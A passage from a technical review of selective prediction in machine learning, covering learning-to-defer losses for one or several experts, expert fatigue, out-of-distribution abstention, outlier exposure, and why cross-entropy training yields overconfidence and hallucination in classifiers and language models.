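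where *K* is the number of classes. With 100 classes and a fee of 0.15, a class that is certainly correct gets 1.15/16, or 7.2%, and each wrong class gets 0.9%. Without the fee, these would be 100% and 0%. The correct class still comes first, but a much smaller error in the network's outputs can now displace it. On CIFAR-100, with a small network deferring to a larger one, raising the fee made the small network noticeably less accurate even on its own training images. The one-versus-all loss has a similar fault.

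Their first remedy is to leave the fee out of training. The developer trains a network to estimate the class probabilities and the expert's chance of being wrong, then adds the fee when the system makes a decision. Changing the fee later requires no retraining. The second remedy keeps the classifier fixed and trains only a deferral score, using two weights for each example. One is the loss from answering, which pushes the score towards deferring, and the other is the loss from deferring, which pushes it towards answering. With a fee of 0.15 they are:

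| Model | Expert | Push towards deferring | Push towards answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 0.15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 1.15 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0.15 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 1.15 |

Only the first row favours deferral. When both are wrong, deferring wastes the fee.

*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) likewise extends two-stage training from abstention to deferral. This suits developers who already have models of several sizes and want to send only some inputs to the larger ones.

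In such a cascade, the simplest rule is to consult the large model whenever the small one is unsure. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) identifies settings where this rule falls short and tests learned alternatives. One alternative labels each validation example +1 if only the large model is right, −1 if only the small one is right, and 0 otherwise, then learns to predict the label from the small model's outputs. If those outputs contain little information about when the large model succeeds, the learned rule may be equivalent to a confidence threshold. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) derive another family of deferral scores for already trained models. The scores compare idealised data distributions on which the model and the expert would each do well, and one version of the resulting rule recovers Chow's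 rule.

Two-stage training can't produce the mushroom specialist in the earlier example, because the classifier is fully trained before deferral training begins. It is more attractive for large networks, which can learn both subjects.

### Restricted model classes

As with abstention, a surrogate loss that is consistent over all possible functions may still fail for a small model. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) studies linear classifiers paired with linear deferral rules. Finding the best pair is computationally hard, and the earlier surrogates can fail even when some pair makes no errors. The paper offers an exact search, practical only for problems of moderate size, and a new surrogate that finds an error-free pair if one exists. It left open whether that surrogate is also consistent over all functions. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024)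 settled the question with a family of losses that have both properties.

Mao and colleagues extended this work to several experts in 2025. With one expert, the logarithm in ordinary cross-entropy is compatible with their guarantee for error-free pairs. With two or more, their proof needs a loss that stays bounded, which excludes the logarithm. The version with the strongest guarantees is

$$1 - q_y - \sum_{j\ \text{right}} q_j$$

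where *q*ⱼ is the probability of deferring to expert *j*. The loss is simply the probability that the network gives to options that would turn out wrong.

### Several experts

With several experts, the system should choose whichever option has the lowest expected error plus fee. Suppose a second expert is right 75% of the time and has a fee of 0.02. The second expert's expected loss is 0.27, compared with 0.30 for the model and 0.35 for the first expert, so the case should go to the second expert. This rule ignores how many cases one person can handle, so it could send everything to the same expert. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) adds limits on each expert's workload.

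Extending the extra-class loss to several experts means adding a class and a term for each one. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show that this gives more weight to images that more experts get right. If six of eight experts are right about an image, the loss has seven terms, and the image counts about seven times as much as in ordinary training. Images that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training emphasizes images where the choice between answering and deferring hardly matters. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) reports that this makes the classifier underfit, even without the extra assumptions needed to produce underfitting with one expert.

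*When More Experts Hurt* proposes a fix called PiCCE, which rewards only the expert with the highest current score among those who are right. This removes the extra weight but can eliminate specialists. If a generalist and a specialist are both right and the generalist's score is slightly higher, training raises the generalist's score and lowers the specialist's, so the generalist is more likely to score higher next time. In Montreuil and colleagues' simulation with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on the inputs that several experts got right.

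Montreuil and colleagues trace these faults to the shared set of probabilities. An image has one correct label, so class probabilities should sum to 1. Experts' chances of being right have no such constraint, because all of them can be right about the same image. An extra-class network nevertheless has to take probability from one expert, or from the classes, to give it to another. Their alternative estimates the two kinds of quantity separately:

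$$-\log p_y - \frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(t_j\log u_j + (1-t_j)\log(1-u_j)\Big)$$

Here *J* is the number of experts, *t*ⱼ is 1 if expert *j* was right and 0 if not, and λ sets how much weight the experts get. The class probabilities *p* sum to 1, while each *u*ⱼ is an independent estimate between 0 and 1. The system defers when the highest *u*ⱼ exceeds the highest class probability. Adding an expert no longer changes the loss on the class outputs, and every expert who is right receives credit.

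They tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts who largely duplicated one another. More such experts add little information, so they should not affect a good method.

| Training loss | System accuracy, 8 experts | System accuracy, 32 experts | Classifier accuracy, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 91.8% | 91.9% | 90.8% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% | 88.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% | 68.0% |
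| Mao and colleagues | 70.3% | 70.3% | 10.5% |
| Classifier without experts | 91.0% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

Asymmetric softmax, an earlier repair, gives valid estimates but still computes each expert's estimate partly from the class scores. Errors about the experts therefore interfere with the classifier, and increasingly so as the number of experts grows. The loss from Mao and colleagues has strong guarantees but performed worst. Its classifier performed at chance, and the system apparently deferred every image. The guarantees concern the minimum of the loss, which training may never get near. Like the mean absolute error, this loss has almost no gradient when the network gives the right options very little probability.

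With one expert and λ = 1, separate estimation uses the same formula as a hybrid loss that Narasimhan and colleagues had already used in 2022 for their first remedy. It also gives up most of the original reason for joint training. The class outputs receive the same gradient as in ordinary accuracy training, whatever the expert can do, so the loss does not directly train the classifier to leave birds to the ornithologist. The experts can influence the classifier only through shared layers. The method with the best result in this comparison therefore estimates how likely the classifier and each expert are to be right and compares the estimates, much as Chow's rule would suggest.

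On CIFAR-10, the system was only about one point more accurate than the classifier alone. On Covertype, a forest land classification task with five trained models as the experts, the system reached 93.4% accuracy. Its own classifier reached 94.1%, apparently on all inputs, so deferral may have slightly reduced accuracy on this task.

A system can also choose what information an expert receives, such as retrieved documents or an additional test. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) shows that a natural surrogate for this problem is inconsistent. Suppose one expert has an expected loss of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, because the information is expensive. Another has a loss of 0.20 either way. The system should use the first expert without the information. A surrogate that multiplies an exponential loss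 for each decision ranks the experts by 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 and 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40. It chooses the second expert because the first expert's score includes the 0.90 loss, even though the system should not give that expert the information.

### Experts whose accuracy changes

All of these methods estimate the expert's accuracy from past answers, but a person's accuracy can change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If an expert's accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.65 during a shift while the model's stays at 0.70, the system should defer to the expert early in the shift and answer by itself later.

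Mou and colleagues let the deferral function depend on time, either through a separate output for each position in a sequence or through a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. The recurrent network also received the outcomes of earlier deferrals. They tested both on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three CIFAR-10H annotators. The recurrent version beat ordinary deferral by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points.

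They then replayed the 200 answers each annotator had actually given. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance. This helps support the simulation, which did not account for real annotators finding some images harder than others. Withholding all feedback about past deferrals reduced performance by at most 0.36 points in the simulation. Most of the gain came from learning at what point each annotator tended to decline, which would help less with a person whose pattern was unknown.

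On chest X-rays, the same approach raised the combined system's average AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84. Mou and colleagues took the pattern of fatigue from a study of radiologists but amplified it to make differences between methods visible, so the size of this gain is a poor estimate of the gain to expect in practice.

Fatigue can also depend on how many cases the system sends. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models accuracy as a function of accumulated workload and trains the deferral policy by reinforcement learning. With this dependence, deciding each case separately is no longer optimal. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time on the first case they receive and 70% on the next, while the model has an 85% chance of being right on case one and 50% on case two. Deciding separately defers both cases, for an expected 1.6 correct answers. If the model keeps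 the first case and the expert receives only the second, the expected number rises to 1.75.

A deployed system also learns about the expert only when it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired doctor, it can't observe that the doctor has recovered. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that occasionally chooses an option at random, which may be hard to justify when the cases are patients. The method also allows the set of available experts to change. Under the paper's assumptions, the method's total loss over *T* cases exceeds that of the best fixed linear rule by an amount that grows no faster than *T*^(2/3). The bound on excess loss per case therefore halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold.

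### Evidence from people

Most results on learning to defer come from simulated experts. Madras and colleagues, Mozannar and Sontag, Mou and colleagues, and the 2026 comparison of multi-expert losses together report experiments on 13 benchmarks built from real datasets, counting a dataset once for each study that uses it. In ten of them, every expert was a simulation or another model. The other three used human answers from CIFAR-10H.

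In the CIFAR-10H comparison by Montreuil and colleagues, separate estimation had the highest system accuracy with 5, 10 and 20 annotators. Its classifier's accuracy stayed at about 89%, while that of the classifier trained with asymmetric softmax fell from 89% with 5 annotators to 47% with 20. This shows that the problems with extra-class losses also occur with real human errors. But the annotators had labelled small pictures of animals and vehicles years earlier, and no system had chosen which pictures to send them.

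That choice matters in two ways. First, the deferred cases may be harder than average, in which case the expert's overall accuracy overstates how well they will do. The optimal rule already allows for this, since *u* is the expert's accuracy on inputs like the one in question. That accuracy can vary between classes, and CIFAR-10H annotators were right on 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses. Second, and more seriously, people may behave differently once they know that a machine has passed them a case, and answers collected beforehand don't measure this.

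*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested this with people working on real conservation data. Participants' accuracy changed significantly depending on what they learned about the system's decision to defer. They did much better when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. The same person's *u* can therefore vary with the message that accompanies the case, so developers need to collect the expert's answers under the conditions in which the system will run.

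## Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

The methods described so far learn when to abstain by using examples that resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. A system may also receive an out-of-distribution input, which is unlike the examples it learned from. A cat-and-dog classifier may mislabel a blurred photograph of a cat, but that is still a familiar kind of input. A photograph of an aeroplane is out-of-distribution, and any label the classifier could give it is wrong.

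A score that detects one of these problems well can be useless for detecting the other. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared confidence scores on 56 networks trained on ImageNet. The table shows the AUROC, in percent, for three of the scores. The nearest-neighbour score measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images, and GRAM checks whether statistics of the network's internal activity look normal.

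| Score | Right from wrong answers, familiar images | Unfamiliar images from correctly classified ones | Unfamiliar images from misclassified ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

GRAM is the best of the three overall at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but it detects errors on familiar images no better than chance. Class probability looks weak in the last column because it gives low scores to both unfamiliar images and misclassified familiar ones. This is not a problem for abstention, since the system should withhold its answer in both cases. Standard tests of out-of-distribution detection count a rejected misclassification as a false alarm, so they can undervalue class probability.

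### Why ordinary training gives no direct signal

Cross-entropy rewards a network for its probabilities on training inputs, all of which belong to the known classes. The network learns how likely each class is on the assumption that one of them is correct, and no term in the loss tests that assumption. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, show that confidence can then fail badly even if the network has learned its probabilities perfectly. For example, suppose that the training data contain cats and dogs but no foxes:

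| Photograph | True chance of cat, dog, fox | Ideal output for cat, dog |
|---|---|---|
| Probable fox | 0.09, 0.01, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.10 |
| Ambiguous pet | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.60, 0.40 |

The ideal classifier divides each known class's probability by the sum of those probabilities, so it is 90% confident that the probable fox is a cat. Any confidence threshold that rejects the fox also rejects the pet. Training the classifier on more photographs of cats and dogs would not help, because its outputs are already optimal for the training task.

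Trained networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the highest class probability as a baseline detector in 2017. But the loss does not require networks to be less confident on these inputs.

### Outlier exposure

The direct remedy is to put unfamiliar inputs into the training data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned trained classifiers on their usual labelled inputs *x* together with unlabelled outliers *x*′, using the loss

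$$-\log f_y(x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log f_c(x')$$

where *f*ᵧ is the probability given to the correct class and *k* is the number of classes. The second term is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes. With ten classes, an even spread on an outlier gives a value of 2.30 before the weight λ, while 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others gives 4.15. The weight was 0.5 for images and 1 for text, small enough to leave accuracy almost unchanged. In use, the system still thresholds its highest class probability, so the training changes the network and not the selection rule.

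The test outliers came from different datasets than the training outliers. In the table, false alarms are familiar images that the system flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers.

| Familiar data | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
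| Tiny ImageNet (200 categories) | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

On a set of film reviews, AUROC rose from 61.6% to 89.3%. This gain is much larger than any from SelectiveNet or Deep Gamblers on familiar inputs, presumably because the outliers supply information that the ordinary training set lacks. A dedicated reject class performed worse than class probabilities here too, even with outlier exposure.

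The results depend heavily on which outliers are used. When Hendrycks and colleagues made them by adding noise to ordinary images, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Outliers from a generative network, trained to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary, raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same classifier with real images as outliers then raised it to 97.2%.

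When a classifier is trained to detect unfamiliar images, the variety of the unfamiliar examples matters more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to images from some of CIFAR-100's categories. The area under its precision–recall curve, which is larger when fewer of the flagged images are ordinary, was 78.5% with ten categories, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty. Their main experiments often used about 800,000 images from a highly varied web collection, and cutting that to 50,000 made almost no difference to detection.

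The outliers used in training need not resemble those the network meets later. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers got better at rejecting emojis and letters. But the training outliers should somewhat resemble the familiar data, or the network can reduce the loss by learning a superficial difference. In the text experiments, processing the outlier sentences to look more like the ordinary ones improved detection significantly. Concentrating on the hardest outliers made the network slightly worse at detecting plain noise.

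### Rejecting both kinds at once

A deployed system has one decision to make about each input, whatever the reason for abstaining. Narasimhan and colleagues assign a cost *c*ᵢₙ to abstaining on a familiar input, a cost *c*ₒᵤₜ to answering an unfamiliar one, and the remaining weight, *w* = 1 − *c*ᵢₙ − *c*ₒᵤₜ, to a wrong answer on a familiar input. The total to minimise is

$$w\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{answered and wrong}) + c_{\text{in}}\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{abstained}) + c_{\text{out}}\,P_{\text{out}}(\text{answered})$$

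where *P*ᵢₙ and *P*ₒᵤₜ are the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The best rule follows from comparing the two options at a single input *x*, whose most probable known class has probability *p*:

1. Answering adds *w*(1 − *p*)*P*ᵢₙ(*x*) for a possible error and *c*ₒᵤₜ*P*ₒᵤₜ(*x*) for possibly answering an unfamiliar input.
2. Abstaining adds *c*ᵢₙ*P*ᵢₙ(*x*).
3. Dividing both by *P*ᵢₙ(*x*) shows that the system should abstain when

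$$w\,(1-p) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

This is Chow's rule when *c*ₒᵤₜ = 0 and a pure test of familiarity when *w* = 0. Suppose *w* is 0.6 and the other two costs are 0.2 each, and let *r* be the ratio of the two densities. The system should then answer when *p* is at least 2/3 + *r*/3. It needs 67% confidence when *r* is 0, meaning the input could only be familiar, and 83% when *r* is 0.5. If *r* is above 1, it should abstain however confident it is. The optimal rule is therefore still a confidence threshold, but the threshold rises as inputs become less familiar.

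*r* is hard to estimate because the developer usually has no sample of the unfamiliar inputs the model will receive. Narasimhan and colleagues tried two methods. The first plugs existing scores for confidence and familiarity into the rule and needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs. The second trains on "wild" data, an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that a developer could collect from a running system. Its loss is the sum of ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled data and a binary loss for distinguishing labelled data from wild data.

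The resulting ratio needs correcting because the wild data include some familiar inputs. If clearly familiar images are a tenth as dense in the wild data as in the training data, then a tenth of the wild data must be familiar. A raw ratio of 0.55 is then corrected to (0.55 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.5.

The tests used CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and measured the area under a curve of combined risk against abstention. When the wild outliers came from a different source than the test outliers, a method without outlier training did best in seven of ten pairings. When both came from the same source, the method trained on the wild data did best in five of seven, although only 10% of that data were outliers. So training for this kind of abstention helps mainly when the developer can sample outliers from the same source as those the model will encounter.

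The version without outliers has a different weakness, its familiarity score. On ImageNet, the combined rule did worse than plain confidence on all eight outlier sets when it used one such score. With another, it did better on five and worse on three.

### Familiar classes in an unfamiliar form

A painting of a cat is unfamiliar to a classifier trained on photographs, but "cat" is still the right answer, and the classifier may well find it. Rejecting everything unusual would waste such answers. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, ask instead whether an input looks more like those the classifier gets right or those it gets wrong. Their score is the likelihood ratio

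$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

where *p*_c is the density of inputs that the classifier answers correctly and *p*_w the density of those it answers wrongly. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses, implies that no other score releases fewer wrong answers while releasing the same share of right ones.

This is Chow's rule in another form, because the ratio and the chance of being right rank inputs in the same order. If the classifier is right 80% of the time overall, a ratio of 1 means an 80% chance of being right and a ratio of 1/4 means a 50% chance. The ratio offers a different way to estimate that order. Heng and Soh's Δ-KNN score finds an input's nearest neighbours among the training examples the classifier got right, and again among those it got wrong, and compares the distances. If the typical distance is 2 to the examples it got right and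 4 to those it got wrong, the score is ln(4/2) = 0.69. Swapping the distances gives −0.69.

The scores were tested on CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. All the scores rank the same classifier's answers on each test set, so they differ only in the ranking. The numbers are AURC multiplied by 100. The shifted test sets mix ordinary ImageNet photographs with altered or unusual ones.

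| Score | ImageNet | With corrupted images | Average of seven test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 9.08 | 15.1 | 8.43 |
| Ordinary nearest neighbours | 10.5 | 16.7 | 9.83 |
| Gap between the two highest logits | 4.83 | 12.6 | 5.67 |
| Δ-KNN | 4.60 | 12.1 | 5.89 |
| Δ-KNN combined with the logit gap | 3.98 | 11.3 | 5.01 |

Separating right from wrong neighbours clearly helps, but the logit gap alone gives most of the improvement over plain confidence, and it requires only one subtraction and no labelled data. On shifted Amazon reviews, the best combination reduced AURC only from 13.9 to 13.6.

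The method also departs from the theory, because the densities in the formula include shifted inputs, but Heng and Soh estimate them from ordinary training examples. The score will be misleading if a shift causes errors where the classifier used to be right. The combined score removed about 65% of plain confidence's excess AURC (the amount above that of a perfect ordering of the same answers) on ImageNet, but only about 47% on the mixture with corrupted images.

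### Whether accuracy brings detection with it

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) argued in *Open-Set Recognition* that better classifiers are automatically better at detecting new classes, which would make many of these methods unnecessary. They trained networks on some of a dataset's classes, such as six of the ten in CIFAR-10, and tested how well the networks separated images of those classes from images of the rest. Across the standard small benchmarks, accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with the AUROC for detecting new ones.

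That figure pools datasets of very different difficulty, which would produce a correlation by itself. Handwritten digits, for example, are easy on both measures. The ImageNet experiment is more informative because it keeps the data fixed and varies the architecture. The correlation there was 0.88 for new categories similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family of networks, it was at least 0.99.

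Vaze and colleagues also tested the effect of improving the classifier's accuracy. Longer training, stronger image augmentation and label smoothing raised the AUROC of plain confidence on TinyImageNet from 57.7% to 82.7%, and using the highest logit instead gave 83.0%. The published AUROC for a leading specialised method was 78.2%, which rose to 82.5% with the same improvements. Much of the published advantage of specialised methods had come from comparing them with a poorly trained baseline.

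Their data are more convincing than their explanation, which is that more accurate networks should be better calibrated and therefore less confident on new classes. Calibration is a property of a network on a particular distribution of inputs, so good calibration on known classes does not imply low confidence on new ones. The ideal cat-and-dog classifier, for example, is perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs, but it gives a 90% probability of cat to an input that is probably a fox.

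Later work found that the correlation was weaker among the most accurate models. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) reports rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.73 between accuracy and the detection of new classes across most difficulty levels, but only 0.34 to 0.43 among the most accurate fifth of models. In that group, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones on familiar images predicted detection better, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.77.

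To rule out differences in architecture, Krumpl and colleagues trained the same network, a ResNet-50, in 56 ways and averaged the results over 21 detection scores. Detection improved with accuracy up to the 76.2% reached by the standard training recipe (a rank correlation of 0.38). Above that level, greater accuracy no longer helped, though the correlation of −0.08 is too weak to show that it did harm. Recipes that blend training images, such as Mixup, compress the network's internal features and make familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Detection performance fell most for scores tuned to networks trained in the standard way, such as SCALE and ReAct. A developer who adopts a new training recipe for its accuracy should therefore test detection again.

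### Questions from an unfamiliar source

Language tasks show most clearly why a system should not reject every unfamiliar input. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Half of their test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets. The model correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions and 40% to 48% of the questions from four of the other five datasets.

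The model's answers with a confidence of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time in the SQuAD half of the test and 45% of the time in the other half, so no single threshold suited both. Kamath and colleagues trained a small separate model to predict whether an answer was right, using the lengths of the passage and the answer and the five highest probabilities. Some of its training questions came from a third dataset that was not in the test.

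| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 48.2% |
| Plain confidence, with the third dataset added to BERT's training | 51.8% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect ordering of the original model's answers | 74.9% |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar questions, answering all of SQuAD and nothing else, would have answered 50% of the questions with 81% accuracy. That is slightly better than plain confidence but worse than either error predictor. The error predictor's advantage almost vanished when all the test questions came from one source, which suggests that it worked mainly by making confidence scores comparable between familiar and unfamiliar questions. When the extra questions came from the same unfamiliar source as the test, training BERT on them and using plain confidence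 worked better than the error predictor (an AURC of 16.4 against 17.9).

Recognising unanswerable questions turned out to be a separate skill. Such questions can look ordinary, and the error predictor identified them little better than chance. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 leading language models on questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers, and these much larger models still had trouble. Increasing model size helped little. Training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, and the decline extended even to mathematics and science, which this training covers.

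Unfamiliar inputs are hard to define for a model trained on much of the internet, so researchers now ask whether abstention learned on one dataset carries over to another. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained small models on questions whose answers depend on dates. Abstention learned by imitating examples transferred partly to other subjects, but reinforcement learning made the models overconfident there. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which also used reinforcement learning, reports that its model abstained better in most domains tested, including some outside its training.

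A confidence ranking can carry over to a new dataset even when the threshold for answering does not. In work from October 2026, Terven and colleagues trained a selector on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where it raised both coverage and the average score. On another dataset, Natural Questions, confidence calibrated elsewhere ranked answers better than before, but the system's average score was negative, which is worse than answering nothing. This can happen when confidence is too high overall, because the system then gives answers that are right less often than the threshold requires. A modest number of labelled questions from the new source would be enough to adjust the threshold without retraining.

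## Why calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs were studied alongside accuracy

Most research on calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs has left the model unchanged, as adjusting a threshold does. Researchers take a network already trained for accuracy, then rescale its confidence or compute a new score from its outputs. They less often ask what the network would have learned from a different training objective.

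Researchers studied calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs alongside accuracy partly because, in mathematical theory, training for accuracy should also produce the right probabilities. They also followed the example of two influential papers, hoped that better models would have more reliable confidence, and used leaderboards that count a blank answer as an error.

### What cross-entropy guarantees

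Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so a network gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the true probabilities. But as Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, this is guaranteed only with unlimited data. A real training set usually contains each photograph once, with one label, so the network gets the lowest loss on that set by giving each photograph's label a probability of 100%.

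Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe what happens next. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the training loss can keep falling only if confidence keeps rising. Suppose a network with two classes is right on every training image and on 73% of new images, and has the same confidence in all its answers:

| Confidence | Cross-entropy on training images | Cross-entropy on new images |
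|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.25 |

Training pushes the network towards the bottom row, although the top row has the best probabilities for new images.

Developers who track only accuracy can miss overconfidence, because it can grow while accuracy improves. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues found that cross-entropy on the test images got worse during the last part of training, while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping earlier would have given better probabilities but lower accuracy. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, involved a similar trade-off. Calibration continued to improve as the penalty increased well past the best setting for accuracy.

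Larger networks tended to be worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error was 4.9% for a 5-layer network and 16.5% for a more accurate 110-layer network. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on two-class problems, so it had been reasonable to trust the theory for the networks of that time.

Temperature scaling corrects miscalibration by fitting one number on held-out images, which takes a fraction of a second. It reduced the larger network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method that fits a matrix of numbers overfitted the held-out images and raised the ECE to 25.5%. With such a simple fix available, few developers had a reason to change the training objective to improve calibration. But true probabilities would also rank answers correctly, and temperature scaling does not reliably do that. It improved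 the ranking for most of the classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested, but tended to worsen it for those that needed a temperature above 1.

Language models also start with a form of cross-entropy training, because pretraining teaches them to predict the next word of a text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain why this produces a weak kind of calibration. If a model gives too much total probability to the responses it rates as likely, scaling that total down would reduce the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum.

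They also prove that a model calibrated in this sense must sometimes state falsehoods, even if its training data contain none. In their setting, each question has one correct answer that follows no pattern, like a birthday, and the training text either gives the answer or says "I don't know." Let *s* be the share of the *N* training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the data. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is at least

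$$s - \frac{2}{M} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where *M* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and δ measures miscalibration. If *s* is 20%, *N* is 100 million and δ is zero, the model must get at least 18% of its responses wrong.

The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared there. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. On such a question, a calibrated model gives a date about as often as its training text would, and that date is a guess. A model that says "I don't know" much more often than its training text does has a larger δ, so the bound no longer implies that it must make errors.

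Pretraining can therefore give a model useful probabilities without teaching it when to abstain. Asked for a birthday it had never seen, an ideal model would assign each date a probability of about 1/365, and a system that answered only above a suitable probability threshold would abstain. But a chatbot that simply generates likely text doesn't apply such a threshold.

### Studies that began with a finished classifier

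Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set the pattern for research on error detection. They asked whether one could predict when a trained classifier would get an example wrong, or when the example came from a different source than the training data. As a baseline, they used the classifier's highest class probability.

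| Task | AUROC for detecting errors | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87% | 66% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 82% | 74% |

The networks were very confident even when they were wrong, and one digit classifier had 91% confidence in its answers on random noise. But they tended to be more confident when they were right, so confidence could rank answers well even though the numbers were misleading. Results on unfamiliar inputs varied more. The AUROC was 95% for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, but only 61% for distinguishing words in newspaper articles from words in weblogs.

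Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper offered tasks, measures and a baseline, which was the classifier's highest class probability. They encouraged other researchers to choose their own classifiers and compare new detectors with the baseline on them. They chose AUROC partly because it doesn't require a threshold, which also meant that nobody had to specify how heavily to penalize an error or an abstention. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and its baseline was still hard to beat five years later.

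Guo and colleagues did much the same for calibration, comparing only methods that adjust the outputs of a trained network. In October 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* still called temperature scaling the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a model after training.

Accuracy stays fixed when two scores rank the same classifier's answers, so any difference in results comes from the scores. This approach also takes little compute, because a researcher can download a trained network instead of training one.

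However, the original paper also contained evidence that additional training can help. Hendrycks and Gimpel attached a second output to a classifier, which they called an abnormality module, and built it in three steps:

1. They trained a classifier together with a decoder, a network that tries to reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal features.
2. They froze both of these parts.
3. They trained a few more layers to tell ordinary training examples from artificially distorted ones, using the internal features and the reconstruction errors.

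On a speech recognition task, the module raised the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar recordings from 80% to 97%. It was trained with simple kinds of noise and tested on recordings with noise from places such as airports and restaurants, so it had learned to detect more than the noises used in training.

Most of this improvement, though, may be of little use for abstention. The classifier got 29.7% of clean speech segments wrong and 30.4% of the noisy ones. A system that refused every noisy recording would withhold answers that were about 70% correct, and its error rate would hardly fall. The class probabilities looked like a poor detector mainly because the noise hardly affected the classifier. A system can thus score well on a benchmark for unfamiliar inputs by abstaining when its users would want an answer, and researchers who never had to specify how much an abstention should count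 against a system could easily overlook this.

### Whether better models had better confidence

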